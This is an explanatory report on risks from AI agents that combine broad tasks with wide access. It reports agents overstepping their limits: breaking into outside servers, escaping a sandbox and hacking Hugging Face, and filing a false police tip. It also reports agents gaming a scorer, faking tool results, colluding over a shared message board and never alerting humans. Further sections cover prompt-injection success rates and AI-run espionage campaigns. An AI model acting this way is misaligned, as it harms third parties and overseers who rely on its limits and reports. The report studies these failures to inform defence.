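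Several causes appear similar to those in the exercises at Anthropic. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

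Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases closer to everyday use than hacking exercises, which invite aggressive behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the four break-ins.

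The cases that Anthropic described in detail arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling, according to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum. In one, Mythos 5 needed data from a local government's map website. It found an access token in the site's configuration file and used it to request the data directly from the server. This resembles the example of the key in the code folder, but here the file belonged to someone else. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had trouble with a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it used a flaw in the university's software to run its calculation there.

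The best-known case required no token or software flaw. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

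Police let anyone submit a public tip form because they want witnesses to come forward without asking first, but they do not consent to made-up tips. Most websites have some feature that relies on visitors' good faith in this way, and an agent with open internet access gets every permission that those sites give the public. Its operator never granted these permissions one by one and would struggle to list them.

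### Critical infrastructure

Operational technology consists of the computers that run physical processes, such as opening valves in a waterworks, switching circuits in a power grid or controlling the temperature of a furnace. Engineers traditionally kept these computers apart from office networks, but many are now linked to those networks for maintenance or data collection, and each link is a possible arrow in an access graph.

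When an AI system can control infrastructure, its errors can cause physical harm. A wrong command can overheat a machine, release a chemical or cut off electricity to a hospital. Restoring the software from a backup doesn't repair a cracked turbine or remove a chemical from the water. Operators often can't pause the process while they work out what went wrong. Some equipment is also decades old and executes any command in the right format without checking who sent it.

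Human attackers have shown how much disruption access alone can cause. In December 2015, intruders broke into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Staff restored the supply partly by operating switches by hand at substations.

Nobody has yet documented an AI agent causing physical damage or injury through operational technology. Self-driving cars have killed people, but they run on software built for driving and are not agents in the sense used here. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can't damage a plant it isn't connected to, and operators have had good reason to be cautious about connecting agents.

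In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They ask infrastructure operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a given purpose, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments. They also recommend designs in which the plant sends out the data an AI system needs, so that the system has no lasting connection into the plant.

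An outward-only flow of data removes the graph's direct arrow from the model to the machinery. The model can still give an operator bad advice, and the operator can act on it, as the employee at Meta did. The agencies want staff to keep the skills to run the plant without AI, and those skills also help them recognise bad advice.

### Poor security practice or AI?

Much of this looks like a problem that existed before AI. A careless contractor with the key from the code folder could have deleted the same database. Meta said its incident would not have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks", and Amazon Web Services also blamed human error for its outage. On this view, companies should focus on protecting their keys rather than on the AI.

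The objection is right about the access. Someone left the key in the folder long before any agent read it, and removing it would protect the company from both contractors and agents. The objection is less convincing about how different users act once they have access. Yang and colleagues gave all 11 models the same tools and tasks, yet some made over-privileged choices far more often than others. Security practice can't explain that difference, because it was the same for every model.

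AISI's experience supports this. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

When companies make the security mistake of giving agents too much access, it is often because a tightly restricted agent is much less useful to them. Information Age cites a survey by Delinea in which 90% of organisations reported pressure on IT staff to relax security controls so that agents could work unimpeded. Delinea sells access-control software, so it has an interest in the result. Information Age also cites Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, in which about 20% of new users let the agent act without approving each step, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience.

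## Why broad tasks and wide access are riskier together

People often word an agent's task and choose its account at different times, without comparing notes. The argument for treating the two as one decision has five steps:

1. A broad task leaves harmful actions among those that would count as success.
2. A persistent agent searches through many possible actions, so it is likely to come across harmful ones.
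3. Wide access makes some of those harmful actions possible.
4. Nothing else reliably stops the agent from taking them.
5. Large accidental harm therefore becomes likely over many runs, even if it is rare in any single run.

The argument doesn't require an agent that wants to do harm. Its steps include claims about how agents behave and how well safeguards work, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to all of them.

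### An illustration in dollars

Take the agent that tidies the company's file server. The figures here are purely an illustration. Given a narrow task, such as deleting last year's temporary files, the agent settles on a destructive reading once in 100,000 runs. Given a broad task, such as cleaning up old files, it does so once in 1,000 runs. A destructive run costs the company $1,000 if the agent's account covers a single folder, and $1 million if it covers the whole server. The expected loss per run is the probability of a destructive run multiplied by its cost:

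| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | $0.01 | $10 |
| Broad task | $1 | $1,000 |

Compared with the safest combination, broadening the task alone adds $0.99 to the expected loss, and widening the access alone adds $9.99. Doing both adds $999.99, about 91 times the sum of the separate increases. A manager who assumes that the agent has a limited account would estimate that loose wording adds about $1 per run. An administrator who assumes that the agent will get precise instructions would estimate that a powerful account adds about $10. If they don't check with each other and the agent gets both loose instructions and a powerful account, both estimates will be far too low.

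The company doesn't need to fix everything at once. By the same arithmetic, narrowing only the task reduces the $1,000 to $10, and narrowing only the access reduces it to $1.

The chance of at least one destructive run also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has the same probability p of being destructive, the chance of at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the broad task, this is 63% after 1,000 runs and more than 99.99% after 10,000. For the narrow task, it is about 10% after 10,000 runs.

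### When simple multiplication fails

Access affects both the probability and the severity of harm, although the table treats them as separate. More access can give an agent more destructive options, but restricting access can also raise the probability of harm, because an agent that can't finish its task by the permitted route may look for another. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, agents did this after ordinary faults, even though their tasks were simple.

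Runs aren't always independent either. Copies of one model may repeat the same mistake, and if agents can leave notes for one another, one agent's discovery can change what all the others do.

Multiplying the chance of a destructive run by its average cost is most misleading when an agent gains access that nobody gave it. Suppose that in one destructive run out of ten, an agent with narrow access finds a way into the whole server. The average cost of a destructive run is then 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,900. For the broad task, the expected loss per run rises from $1 to $100.90, although the company hasn't changed any permissions. Even if the agent gains this access in only one destructive run out of 100, the expected loss is $10.99. A company that calculated its risk from the account's permissions would still estimate the loss at $1.

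### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag.

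OpenAI (2026) ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI's August technical report adds that the models also lacked the company's usual system prompts (standing instructions) and its auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, which drove most of the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

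The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network and that did have internet access. Many research workloads shared one credential for this store. Agents that were supposed to work alone could therefore leave files there for one another, and in May, during training, they began to do so. In the first such message, an agent asked whether anyone had a file it was missing. The store gradually became a message board, and OpenAI missed several signs of trouble:

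| Date | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | No effective action, and the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
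| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package store until it failed, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator rights | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw, rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

The rebuilt store had other flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent discovered a flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets, which exposed credentials for its live systems. Other agents reproduced the attack and built on it. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access across several groups of servers.

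By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models or datasets.

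Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, as agents were taking over one of its research clusters, and staff connected the two incidents the next day.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and Hugging Face both said at first that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the new message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts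 and fail them if they hadn't used the named flaw.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the attack did not improve their scores.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reached this conclusion after six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them.

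This was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of the model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The basic sequence of events is more certain than the motives because both companies' accounts also include it.

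### Tasks with no permitted solution

ExploitGym is a poor example of a broad task. METR found that the instructions clearly limited agents to the named flaw, with a warning that they would fail if they used any other method. But many tasks could not be done that way.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may just have been very hard, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. The estimate is higher than 22%, possibly because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

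Something similar had happened in training. OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular date and time. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. The training process rewarded it for succeeding. The instruction specified the time to the second, so the agent's behavior can't be explained by vague wording that left too many options open.

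The first step of the argument is therefore too narrow. An agent may turn to harmful actions when it runs out of acceptable ones, which can happen sooner with a strict task than with a broad one. The four Claude break-ins all involved an unclear scope, and three also involved a blocked task. For an ordinary company, a more precise instruction helps only if somebody has checked that the agent can carry it out.

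### How far agents search

OpenAI varied how persistently its agents worked by giving them a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its public products allow. Agents set to work harder joined the message board more often. This doesn't prove that working longer makes an agent more reckless, because an agent that works longer also has more time to come across a message board. But the extra searching raises the risk either way.

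The agent that started the main board noticed early on that it could create folders in the package store. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible, and only then used a folder name to ask other agents for help. About ten hours after that, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The original agent handed over its notes, and the new agent assigned work to others, which passed some of it on. The search could then continue after any one agent's budget ran out.

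About 1,200 agents eventually used the board. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, because the results would help the others. Limiting each agent's working time would have shortened individual searches but would not have erased earlier agents' posts.

Agents don't always persist, however. Anthropic reran the case in which an internal research model had broken into another company's systems after its target shut down. In the reruns, researchers told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. When they restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. Its persistence depended partly on whether it had an acceptable way to stop and on how far it had already gone.

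### Access that nobody granted

OpenAI's agents had narrow permissions. They could install packages, but the sandbox blocked their direct route to the internet. In practice they could reach much more, because the package store could connect to the internet and had unknown flaws, and because people elsewhere had left working credentials in public places. One intermediate system in the attack was an application that anyone could use without logging in, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

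Wide access made the harm possible, as stated in the third step, but only if "access" means everything the agents could reach, not just what they were permitted to use. OpenAI could not have found all of that by listing its agents' permissions. It could have found some of it, because it had designed the shared credential itself and its staff had seen agents on the internet in May. The unknown flaws are harder to plan for, especially as models become better at exploiting them.

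### What else could have stopped them

The agents' own judgement might have stopped the attack. Many recognised that it was out of scope, and a few refused to take part. After weighing the matter, one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in.

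The agents kept to some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped it. Around the same time, the agents were breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

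Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some saw no way to report the problem, and others decided that reporting it wasn't their task.

Better monitoring would probably have caught the attack. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company checked. These results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

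In Anthropic's equivalent tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents. But a different set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in because the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results faked by agents, although all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts came from a different record.

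The fourth step therefore held in the July 2026 tests, but it need not always hold for agents. OpenAI had switched off several of its existing safeguards, and Hugging Face's defences eventually stopped the attack. The step is most likely to hold where companies leave out such safeguards, as an office might when it connects an agent to an old server.

### From one run to many

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs, and about 700 agents, a few percent at most, joined the attack. Most of these agents would probably never have found a way into Hugging Face alone, and they joined within hours of learning that another agent had, so their failures were not independent. The number of runs mattered because it gave the agents many chances to make a first discovery, which then spread to others through the message board.

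The final step also includes the claim that the harm will be large. The agents gained far more power than they used. One noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running servers and held back because of the ethical risk, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Most were looking for information about a scorer, so they copied data and left the site working, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. An agent with the same access that was trying to free disk space might have done much more damage in far fewer steps. Whether Hugging Face's losses could have spread to the site's many users is a separate question from how the agents got in.

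### Does the model matter more than the task or the access?

Most agents don't break into other companies when they get stuck. This suggests an objection to the whole argument, that a model's dispositions (how it tends to act) matter more than its task or access. A well-behaved model that stops at a boundary can have a badly worded task and a powerful account without doing much harm.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran several models through a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The task and the access were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying they were in a simulation, and this time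 they were right.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the rate "could" fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and the word "could" suggests that the figure is a best case. OpenAI also attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another.

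This second result supports the objection less than it seems to. OpenAI changed the setup around the model, and the Codex system prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds. A system prompt is part of the task specification, so some of the improvement may have come from better instructions. The harness may also have changed which tools the agent had. The experiment shows that the same model can be far safer in a different setup, which is close to what one would expect if risk depends on tasks and access.

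The internal research model's role also supports the objection. METR estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. That share depends on how many runs each model had, so it doesn't measure how often each model's runs joined the attack, but the model's training makes the explanation plausible. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs that produced it, because the training sometimes rewarded them.

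So dispositions matter a great deal, but the rates remain above zero. In the dollar illustration, a 100-fold improvement in the model's behaviour would cut the expected loss from a broad task with wide access from $1,000 to $10 per run. A company that ran the agent a million times would still expect ten destructive runs and $10 million in losses. If the account covered only one folder and the agent couldn't get beyond it, the same ten runs would cost $10,000 in total.

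Companies also know less about a model's dispositions than about the accounts they give it. Anthropic tests its models for bad behaviour before release, but admits that those tests did not predict misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. An ordinary customer can't retrain a model, only choose a different one, but can quickly rewrite a task or replace an account. Even experts can easily misjudge what an account gives access to, though, as OpenAI's experience shows.

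Ranking the three in general makes little sense, because each changes the effect of the others. Anthropic's 30% comes from an exercise that resembled a real break-in, and the same models might have a negligible rate on a solvable office task.

### Human staff have wide access too

Companies have long given people vague jobs and powerful accounts. A systems administrator may be told only to keep the servers running, yet can usually delete everything on them. Staff also make mistakes. During the OpenAI incident, people gave many workloads the same credential and let the test continue after the alert in June. If businesses accept these risks from people, it may seem unfair to demand more of agents.

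Broad tasks and wide access are riskier together partly because of scale. OpenAI argues that security teams have relied on human attackers having limited attention and difficulty coordinating, while agents can share discoveries and try many routes at once. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as a new kind of threat, since the alternative explanation is that its own security was poor, but METR's evidence supports it on this point. Hundreds of agents changed plans within hours of a discovery, and they often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work.

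Similarity among agents makes it less likely that one of them will alert a human when something goes wrong. In a company with 1,200 employees, managers can usually hope that at least one will bring an objection to them. Some of the 1,200 agents on the board objected, but METR found none that told a human.

Most employees also know that they can lose their jobs or face prosecution for what they do. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the company that runs it. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control.

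This evidence doesn't prove that an agent is more dangerous than a person in any single job, because neither OpenAI nor METR measured how often employees with similar access cause comparable accidents. A tired or hurried person may well be the greater risk. Comparing agents with staff is most reasonable when one agent works on a task that a colleague can check, using an account that doesn't allow irreversible actions. It is much less reasonable when a company starts thousands of copies at once and gives them all the same credential.

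## Misuse by attackers and malicious users

OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but many people would like an agent that does this. They can get one in two ways. In direct misuse, someone gives a capable agent a harmful task and a target. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent whose owner has already given it access.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

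Human operators picked the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the copied data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

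Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed.

Outside researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure in particular. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen, who thought the operation was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) pointed to the low success rate and the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic says it shared the indicators privately.

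The figure also leaves out work that people did outside Claude, including the preparation, because Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that humans built the software framework around Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Klein estimates that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude. This estimate also comes from Anthropic, but it is the more useful number because labour limits how many victims a group can attack at once.

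### Larger attacks in 2026

A year later, one person attacked far more organisations. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites of more than 100 companies. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker directed agents at over 1,200 sites from 25 September and did not need to do anything after that. The agents ran on DeepSeek's models and Claude Code and cost about $5,000.

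That works out at $50 per successful breach but only about $4 per site attacked, so the hacker could afford to fail more than nine times out of ten. The damage seems to have been modest at the companies that commented. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had accessed sensitive information, and that the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held none. Another hacker using the same free software stole credit card details.

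In November, Google described what it believes is the first attack that AI ran with no human involved. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system studied security fixes for widely used software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote and launched attacks. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites. If Google is right, the constant human checking that sceptics found in the 2025 campaign is no longer necessary, at least for attackers who don't mind leaving obvious traces.

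Misuse can do serious harm even when the AI has little autonomy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step. In one of the largest, an attacker who had broken into a software supplier used Claude to help extract data from thousands of the supplier's customers. Most of the methods in these cases were familiar, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched software, but AI made them easier to use on many victims at once.

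The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 reported attacks for 2025 in which someone stated or credibly suspected the use of AI, and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. These counts are a rough guide to the trend, since some of the growth may reflect greater interest from journalists and security firms. The share of attacks in which the AI itself reportedly did attack work rose from 16% to 45%, and this share is less sensitive to the volume of reporting.

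### Harmful work in ordinary-looking parts

Suppose someone asks an agent for a list of every account that can open the finance folder. An administrator might want the list before tidying up permissions, an auditor might want it once a year, and a thief might want it to decide whose password to steal. The request and the correct answer are the same in all three cases.

Much of a cyberattack consists of steps that people also request for legitimate reasons. A program that only sorts invoices has no reason to accept such requests, so its developer could block them. A general-purpose coding agent routinely receives them from legitimate users, and blocking them all would make it useless for much of its normal work. The agent's breadth makes it worth buying, but it also makes harmful requests harder to distinguish from legitimate ones.

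In the 2025 campaign, the attackers' framework gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and the operators posed as security testers working to defend the victims. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed them, but by then they had broken into some of their targets.

Counting suspicious techniques doesn't solve the problem either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, though the group had used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had chained the steps together so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack by itself. The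 sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it probably misses those who hid their purpose best.

### Restricted access to models with strong cyber skills

When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a developer can look at who is making it. Guru and colleagues describe three levels of control at Anthropic. On its most capable models, the company automatically blocks some work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It routes riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive security practitioners keep using the models. Through Project Glasswing, it also studies its most capable model's offensive skills before releasing the model to the wider public.

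Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recalls that when Anthropic first restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, one concern was the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, which is more dangerous than finding them. Few models were good at this at the time. In the original tests on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents later tried to cheat on, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. One other model solved 54, and the rest solved fewer than 15 each.

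The case for restriction is strongest while such skills are rare, because software makers can use the time to repair flaws before most attackers have a model that can exploit them. Restriction may also have kept some attackers out. In its 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, but plenty on older ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, and Fable and Mythos also have extra safeguards.

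Safety filters can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face began investigating the July break-in, it sent logs of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacking agents were running without such filters.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, to help reconstruct the attack. The work took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. Running the model on its own systems also meant that the company didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials elsewhere.

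Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have their own capable model tested and ready before an emergency. Preparing one is easier for an AI company with its own hardware than for a hospital or a town council. A verification scheme could help such organizations, but only if they join before they need it or can get approval within hours.

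Open-weight models also limit what access restrictions can achieve. GLM-5.2 is as available to attackers as it was to Hugging Face, and developers cannot ban someone who runs a model on their own computer. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that attackers can use open models that are similarly capable and cost less, though they may be harder to set up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that governments may need to restrict such models. Opponents of such restrictions reply that open models help defenders more than attackers, and cite Hugging Face.

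One incident can't settle this disagreement for either side. But unless open models fall under the same limits, restricting a commercial model only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how far the best open models lag behind it. Monitoring has a similar weakness, since attackers can use other models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to use Claude, because a model of its own would have been less likely to expose it.

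### The confused deputy

Restricting access to a model also gives attackers a reason to steal access from others. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But during these attempts, the group inserted malicious instructions into another AI company's automated testing system, causing the system to disclose its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The group then used the stolen keys to run further attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name.

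The testing system was authorized to hold those keys, but it used its authority on behalf of a stranger. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy named it in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

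Programmers can fix a compiler like this by having it use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for any file the user names. This works because the compiler can always identify which file name came from the user. A language model cannot identify whose words it is acting on as dependably, because the manager's request and a stranger's email both enter the prompt as text, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

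Telling an agent to ignore every instruction it finds while working would stop it from doing useful things. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a problem report, learns that the problem depends on another one, and sensibly reads that report too. An agent also has to follow the documentation for its tools. They argue that a helpful change of plan differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it alters the task. A model can judge both, but not with certainty, and an attacker can look for the improper requests it fails to refuse, even if they are only 1% of the total.

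Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its safety rules. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless when given to a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous when given to an agent that can change a database. The injected text may ask for something that looks ordinary, such as forwarding last month's invoices, which would be unremarkable if the finance director had asked for it.

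### How often hijacking works

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent did routine jobs in simulated settings, such as an office with email and a calendar, while some of the material it read contained an attacker's instructions. The best existing attack got the agent to do what the attacker wanted 11% of the time. After specialists wrote new attacks aimed at this model, the best one worked 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts at each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

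Models have since become harder to hijack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that strong attacks succeeded about one time in 20 with a single attempt and about one time in three with ten attempts. This test and the earlier one used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement precisely. Both suggest that the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger, because an outsider who can email an agent once can usually do so ten times.

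### Three conditions for data theft

In 2025, Willison argued that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the attacker has full control of the model.

An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions. The inbox is full of private data, anyone in the world can put text into it, and the assistant can send messages. A stranger could email the company a request to forward its recent invoices, and the assistant might comply while sorting the morning's post. More limited versions are safer:

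| What the assistant can do | Private data? | Untrusted content? | Way to send data out? | Could a stranger's email make it leak data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole inbox and send replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See only the message it is answering, and reply | No | Yes | Yes | No, because it has only the stranger's own message |
| Read and answer mail from colleagues only | Yes | Only if a colleague forwards it | Yes | Only through a forwarded message |
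| Read the whole inbox and write drafts | Yes | Yes | Only if a person sends the draft | Only if that person misses it |

The third condition is easy to misjudge because an assistant that can't send email may still be able to open web pages, and a request to a web page can carry data. Christodorescu and colleagues include data theft through Microsoft Copilot among 11 case studies of attacks on agent systems. They trace it partly to excess privilege and partly to a failure to control where information could flow.

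Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. To wipe the inbox, an attacker needs only an assistant that reads untrusted content and has permission to delete mail, so the version that drafts emails but can't send them could still be dangerous if it can delete old messages.

### What changes when someone intends the harm

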